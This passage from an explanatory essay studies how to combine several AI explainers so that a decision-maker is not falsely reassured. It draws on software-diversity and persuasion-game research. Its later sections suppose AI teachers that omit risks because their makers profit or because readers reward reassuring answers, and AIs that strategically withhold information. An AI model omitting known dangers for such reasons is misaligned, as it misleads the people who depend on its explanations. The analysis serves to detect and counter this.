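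An experiment could test false reassurance directly. Researchers would give everyone a favourable explanation of the same plan and ask for the probability that the plan has a serious risk the explanation doesn't mention. Participants would then read a second favourable explanation, either from a teacher that tends to omit the same things as the first or from one whose omissions are independent. If both groups lowered their estimates equally, they would be ignoring the correlation. The researchers could tell half of each group how often the two teachers omit the same risks, to see whether it helps. A vague caution that the teachers may omit similar risks probably wouldn't be enough, since the students with the pruned fault trees had a similar caution and barely adjusted for it.

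## Can the teachers be made to differ where it matters?

Two teachers kept apart can still omit the same factor if both find it hard. The director might do better with teachers that find different factors hard, so that each tends to cover what the other leaves out. When engineers seek such differences on purpose, they call it forced diversity. A manager separates the authors and also makes them use different methods, tools or materials.

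### When two teachers have different weak points

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the Eckhardt and Lee model to authors who work in different ways. They allow two populations, A and B, each with its own difficulty for every factor. For any one factor, a type A teacher and a type B teacher still omit it independently, so the chance that both do is the product of its two difficulties. Averaging over all the factors that might decide the plan gives:

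P(both omit) = (mean difficulty for A) × (mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

A covariance can be negative, unlike the variance in the last term of Eckhardt and Lee's formula. The covariance is negative if the factors that are unusually hard for A tend to be easier than average for B.

In the earlier plan, each of ten factors is equally likely to be the decisive one. Suppose type A teachers omit the tenth factor 90% of the time, type B teachers omit the ninth 90% of the time, and each type omits each of its other nine factors 5% of the time.

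| Factor | Difficulty for A | Difficulty for B | Both omit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first eight | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Ninth | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| Tenth | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Average of all ten | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.011 |

Both teachers in the mixed pair omit the decisive factor 1.1% of the time, compared with 1.8% if their omissions were independent and 8.3% for two type A teachers. The contrast grows with more teachers. Five of type A all omit the factor 5.9% of the time, but three of type A and two of type B all omit it only 0.02% of the time. Littlewood and Miller also proved that, other things being equal, spreading the teachers as evenly as possible across the types is best. With five teachers and three types, for example, a 2-2-1 split is better than 3-1-1.

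One shared weak point can undo most of this benefit. If the eighth factor has a difficulty of 0.9 for both types, both teachers in the mixed pair omit the decisive factor 9.2% of the time, twice the rate expected if their omissions were independent. The eighth factor accounts for 88% of those joint omissions. Two teachers could differ in style, maker and training and still both fail to tell the director about a factor that is difficult for both.

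It is uncertain how often real authors have opposite weak points. In their review, Littlewood and colleagues report that the difficulties for the two universities in Knight and Leveson's experiment were positively correlated. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in another experiment, which used planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

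Individual pairs can do better than the average. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) used Knight and Leveson's data to pair every Virginia program with every California program. In 90 of the 162 pairs, both programs failed at least once, and in 54 of those 90 they never failed on the same input. However, many of the programs failed so rarely that even independent failures would seldom have coincided, and identifying those 54 pairs took a million inputs.

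Different weak points also help only a reader who looks for differences. Suppose there are three decisive factors, and three teachers each mention only one, with no overlap. A director who reads all three explanations learns about every factor, but one who accepts only what most of the teachers say learns about none. That director would have done better with three identical teachers, who would all have mentioned the same factor. Littlewood and colleagues mention the same problem in software, where using different methods can reduce the reliability of a system that votes.

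### The price of a weaker teacher

A teacher with different weak points may also be worse overall. But if the director has no reason to expect two type A teachers to do better than two of type B, or the reverse, mixing them is the right choice on average. Let a factor's difficulty be a for type A and b for type B. A mixed pair then omits the factor with probability ab, and the two unmixed pairs omit it with probabilities a² and b². Because (a − b)² is never negative, ab is never more than the average of a² and b². If the unmixed pairs are equally good overall, the mixed pair is therefore at least as good as either.

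This argument is inconclusive when one type is better. The table compares different partners for a type A teacher, which omits the tenth factor 90% of the time and the others 5% of the time.

| Partner | Omits each of the first nine | Omits the tenth | Omits the decisive factor when alone | Both omit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another type A teacher | 5% | 90% | 13.5% | 8.3% |
| Weak teacher, nearly as bad on the tenth | 50% | 85% | 53.5% | 9.9% |
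| Weak teacher, good on the tenth | 50% | 5% | 45.5% | 2.7% |
| Specialist who mentions only the tenth | 100% | 5% | 90.5% | 5.0% |

The specialist would be terrible as the only teacher, but it is a better partner than a second copy of the first teacher. The teacher in the second row differs from type A and is even slightly better on the hard factor, yet it makes the pair worse. A partner's overall quality is therefore a poor guide to its value, which depends on how well it covers the factors that the first teacher omits.

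The director often won't know which teacher is better. Popov and colleagues asked when forced diversity is still a safe choice. To apply this to teachers, say a teacher is poor if it omits decisive factors more often than the director can accept. A pair can't omit more than its better teacher does alone, so the pair is acceptable if either teacher is. Suppose a type A teacher has a 10% chance of being poor and a type B teacher has a 40% chance. If the director takes one of each, both are poor 4% of the time. If the director instead tosses a coin for each choice, each teacher has a 25% chance of being poor, and both are poor 6.25% of the time.

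With q for the probability that a teacher is poor, taking one of each type gives the better guarantee unless the director would pick the better type with a probability above:

1 / (1 + √(q of better type / q of worse type))

Here the threshold is two-thirds. A director who usually picks well, but not that reliably, is still safer with one of each.

Popov and colleagues describe a dilemma for someone who knows which type is better. Two type A teachers would both be poor only 1% of the time, compared with 4% for the mixed pair, but the mixed pair might still omit fewer factors because its members have different weak points. For AI teachers, the 1% is too low if both are runs of the same model. They would almost always be good or poor together, so both would be poor about 10% of the time and the mixed pair would be safer.

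Popov and colleagues illustrate their result with programs that solve a mathematical puzzle, 217 written in C and 29 in Pascal. About 2.3% of all possible pairs failed, compared with 1.6% of pairs with one program in each language. These mixed pairs did better because each contained a Pascal program, and Pascal programs had faults half as often as C programs. Different weak points don't explain the gain, because when both programs had faults, mixed pairs failed 76% of the time, compared with 60% for all pairs. Only three Pascal programs had faults, so the evidence is limited, but it shows that a benefit from mixing doesn't prove that the programmers made different mistakes.

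### What teachers share by accident

Two teachers can also omit the same factor because an outside influence, such as the wording of the director's request, affects both. In *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, Salako and Strigini (2013) studied such influences in software projects, where separate teams may receive the same clarifications or use the same test cases.

Suppose teachers omit the lead 10% of the time with one wording and 50% of the time with another, and the director chooses between the wordings without knowing this. If both teachers get the same wording, they both omit the lead 13% of the time, the average of 1% and 25%. If the director chooses a wording separately for each teacher, they both omit it 9% of the time. Each teacher still omits the lead 30% of the time overall, but one unlucky choice no longer affects both.

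Salako and Strigini proved that when two authors of the same type share an influence, replacing it with two separate draws from the same range never makes the average result worse. The same holds for authors of different types if the influence tends to push both in the same direction. A tight word limit probably does this, since it would make almost any teacher leave out more.

Both results hold only if everything else stays the same, which is a demanding condition. If the director gives both teachers an accurate record of the city's pipes, the record is a shared influence, but it makes each teacher more likely to mention lead. Withholding it from one teacher would make the two more separate, but it would also make the pair less likely to mention lead.

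How much rewording a question helps probably depends on the omission. Littlewood and colleagues describe a test in which Ammann and Knight slightly altered inputs that had made the missile defence programs fail, then ran the same programs on them. The programs failed again between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. A teacher that left out the lead almost by chance may mention it when the director rephrases the question, but one that treats pipes as irrelevant to disinfection may never mention it. In the research on prompting for diversity, rewording a request mostly redistributed the ideas that models already gave.

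Linking the teachers on purpose can sometimes work better than keeping them completely separate. Salako and Strigini suggest deliberately linking two developments, for example by letting teams choose their own algorithms but requiring the choices to differ. The director could likewise show the first explanation to the second teacher and ask it to cover different points. The two explanations would no longer be independent, but the second teacher might become less likely to omit what the first omitted. It might also adopt the first teacher's view of what the plan is about, so the director should get the second teacher's own explanation before showing it the first.

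### Choosing models by measured difference

Companies now offer enough models that the director could choose a pair by how much they differ. The maker's name is a poor guide to that difference, and using a different coding agent helped only a little in the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment. Tieman and Markou tested whether the way models write predicts how often they fail together. They collected up to 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, about 190,000 answers, and used file compression to compare the models.

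A compression program shortens a text by finding repeated patterns. If two answers take up much less space when compressed together than separately, they share patterns. Some of that similarity comes from using the same characters equally often, so Tieman and Markou shuffled each answer, measured the similarity again, and removed the part that persisted. The rest reflected how the models ordered their text.

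Tieman and Markou then compared this measure with shared failures on ten benchmarks unrelated to the original requests. Corrected for chance, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the pairs least different in structure and 0.086 among the most different, a fall of 48%. Differences in meaning showed no such benefit, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes. The structural measure still predicted shared failure after they accounted for differences in meaning and in the models' accuracy. The relationship was modest (a rank correlation of −0.22), but it ran in the same direction on all ten benchmarks and was strongest on two of the hardest.

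This is the best evidence so far that someone can pick less similar models without seeing how they were trained, but the choice is easy to get wrong. Without the correction for shuffled text, the pairs that looked more different failed together slightly more often.

The result may not carry over fully to omissions. Tieman and Markou counted a shared failure only when both models gave the same wrong answer. Their measure therefore falls if two models start giving different wrong answers, and that kind of fall would not help with omissions. They also observed existing pairs of models, and they leave open whether choosing the most different pairs would make a group of models more reliable.

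If the correlation between omissions fell from 0.6 to 0.3, two teachers who each omit the lead 20% of the time would both omit it 8.8% of the time instead of 13.6%. The director would notice the improvement, but the rate would still be more than double the 4% expected if the teachers' omissions were independent.

More directly, the director could test the candidates on past plans whose decisive factors are known, and choose the pair with the fewest factors that both models omit. This measures what the director cares about and automatically penalises pairs that include a weak model. But thirty-eight models form 703 pairs, and on a test with a few dozen factors, some pairs will do well by chance. The director should therefore check the chosen pair on plans that weren't used to choose it.

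### Different materials, readers and tasks

The director can also use ordinary teachers and change what each one reads, whom it writes for or what it has to do.

Giving teachers different source material resembles what engineers call functional diversity. An aircraft may have instruments that use different physical principles to estimate its speed or altitude, so that one blocked sensor doesn't make them all wrong. One AI teacher could read the design of the treatment plant, while another reads the pipe records and test results from customers' taps. A gap in one set of documents would affect only one teacher. Littlewood and colleagues caution that different sensors don't guarantee independent failures in the software that processes their readings. Similarly, both teachers might find evidence of lead pipes and still decide that a director doesn't need to hear about them.

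Dividing the material also has a drawback, because a teacher that saw only the disinfectant or only the pipes would have trouble recognising a danger that comes from the two together. Giving every teacher the main plan and then adding different material for each would be safer.

Asking a teacher the same question as a beginner and as an expert can reveal risks that it leaves out when writing for a lay reader. The models in IatroBench covered more of the sensitive actions for doctors than for patients, but Gringras scored the two answers separately, so the results don't show what a reader of both would still miss. The expert version can have gaps too, since all six models missed the same action in one of the doctors' scenarios. The director would need help to read the expert version, but can ask the teacher to explain every hazard in it that the simple version leaves out.

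A third option is to tell one teacher to look only for what is missing. Results from Fox and colleagues suggest that this teacher should first read the plan itself and list its dangers, and only then check whether the first explanation mentions each one.

A teacher that looks hard for danger will probably raise more false alarms. Suppose it omits only 5% of real dangers but wrongly reports one in 20% of safe plans, while an ordinary teacher omits 20% of real dangers and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose also that their errors are independent and 30% of plans contain a danger. Of 1,000 plans, the first teacher will be the only one to give a warning on 57 dangerous plans and 133 safe ones. These lone warnings are right 30% of the time, so they leave the director's estimate of the danger unchanged. But if neither teacher gives a warning, the probability of danger falls to 0.6%, so the main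 benefit of the first teacher may be that the director can be more confident in a plan when it reports no danger.

Adding a human specialist makes the teachers differ more than any choice of model does, because people and models learn in different ways. Indirect evidence is mixed on whether they also find different things hard. In Kohli's test, human disagreement explained little of the models' shared error, but in Spiro's study, the models' forecasting errors varied by topic much as people's did. Neither study tested whether a specialist would supply the factor that several AI explanations left out.

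It makes more sense to choose specialists by the parts of the system that the plan touches, such as the plant, pipes, taps and customers, than by the dangers that come to mind. A corrosion engineer would be an excellent partner for the AI teachers, like the specialist in the table who mentions only the tenth factor, but a director who knew to call one would already suspect the pipes.

### Teachers with an interest in silence

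In the cases so far, the teachers omitted things only because they lacked the information or rated it unimportant. A teacher might also omit something because its maker gains from the omission. The maker could sell chloramine equipment, for instance, or earn more when readers like what they read. Economists have studied when a decision-maker can learn the truth from informed parties who each want to influence the decision.

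*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. The parties' information is verifiable, so they can stay silent but can't get away with lying. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises a result that everything comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

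Suppose one informant sells corrosion inhibitors and the other supplies chloramine. If the city has lead pipes and the director is about to approve the plan without protection, the inhibitor company would gain by proving that the pipes are there, so it would speak up. If the city has no lead pipes, the chloramine supplier would gain by proving that. One informant therefore has a reason to speak in either case. But if both informants sell chloramine equipment, neither wants to reveal lead pipes, and the condition fails in the case where the director needs it.

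Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what each party wants. A director who knew that lead mattered could treat a supplier's failure to mention the pipes as a bad sign, since a supplier with good news about them would have shared it. This scepticism doesn't help someone who has never heard that disinfectants can affect pipes. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition is not generally enough for unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-makers.

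Competition can even reduce what people learn. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine two drug companies that each decide whether to reveal how well their drug works for each patient. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work well. The table shows the share of patients who buy each company's drug.

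| | Company 2 stays silent | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 stays silent | 25% and 25% | 40% and 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20% and 40% | 34% and 34% |

Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does, so neither reveals anything, even though both would sell more if they agreed to reveal. If each company can also publish facts about the other's drug, each gains by exposing its rival, and full disclosure becomes a stable result. This gives the director a reason to let every teacher discuss the whole plan and its alternatives, rather than only the part supplied by that teacher's maker.

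Gentzkow and Kamenica prove a general version of this. If each party alone could reveal as much as all of them together, competition never produces less information than the parties would choose to reveal jointly. But if all the parties would prefer not to mention the lead, they would jointly choose silence, and the theorem allows that outcome. The model also assumes that no party can drown out the others with useless messages, which is optimistic for readers who overlook a warning in a long answer.

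### When different biases cancel out

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, apply this line of work to AI systems. They ask whether a person can do as well with several AIs that have different goals as with one AI whose goals exactly match the person's. The person can if a single weighted average of the AIs' utilities (numerical measures of how good an outcome is by each AI's goals) is close to the person's own utility for every action the person could take and every way the facts could turn out.

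In one example, a doctor consults several medical AIs, each built or sponsored by a different drug company. Each AI's objective favours better treatment but also its company's drug. If all the relevant companies take part, these biases cancel when the objectives are averaged, leaving the doctor's own goal.

The proof compares the actual outcome with what would happen if one AI gave the person all the information needed to choose the best action. In equilibrium, no AI can gain by changing its behaviour alone, so the actual outcome must score at least as high as that alternative on every AI's values. It must therefore score at least as high on a weighted average of those values that matches the person's own, which means the person does at least as well as with full information. If the match is off by at most ε, the person does at most 2ε worse.

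The next table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each party values two decisions in a city with lead pipes.

| Decision | Director | Chloramine supplier's AI | Inhibitor supplier's AI | Average of the two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the plan as it is | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Approve it with corrosion protection | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Neither AI shares the director's values, but their average matches them exactly. If the second AI is replaced with another from a chloramine supplier, every average is 0.6 and 0.4, which favours the unprotected plan. The mismatch ε is then 0.3, so the theorem guarantees the director only 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, less than the 0.3 from approving the plan blindly. Adding a hundred more AIs with the same interest would leave the guarantee at 0.1.

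Different interests aren't enough either, because the AIs also have to take one another into account. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability two-thirds, and the two lawyers' interests add up exactly to the judge's. If each lawyer acts as if the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since a judge with no information would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reports "innocent" whenever the defendant is innocent and half the time when the defendant is guilty, which is just enough to make the judge acquit. The judge then reaches the right verdict two-thirds of the time, no more often than by always convicting. A director could be in the same position when consulting several AIs if their makers designed them for readers with a single adviser.

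Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of AIs can match a person's values better than any single AI. They had one model rate films under 100 different prompts. The best weighted combination had about 75% less error than the best single prompt in predicting average human ratings. A simple average did worse than the best single prompt, so the benefit depended on finding the right weights. Their theorem requires that such weights exist, but the user doesn't have to know them. It also assumes that the AIs reach an equilibrium and that the user draws the right conclusions from everything they reveal. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that both are strong assumptions.

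The makers of AI teachers can have a common interest in leaving things out even if none of them sells chloramine. If readers give higher ratings to short, reassuring explanations, every maker gains when its teacher omits an awkward complication, so competition for readers would lead rival companies' teachers to make the same omission.

To remedy this, the theory implies adding someone who gains from revealing information. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe related work by Dewatripont and Tirole, in which an organisation that needs costly research does better to hire two advocates for opposite sides than one neutral investigator. The director could pay a reviewer for each decisive factor that the teachers left out and that a later check confirms. False alarms would earn nothing, so the reviewer would have a reason to look for real dangers, but payment could not make the reviewer report a danger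 they knew nothing about.
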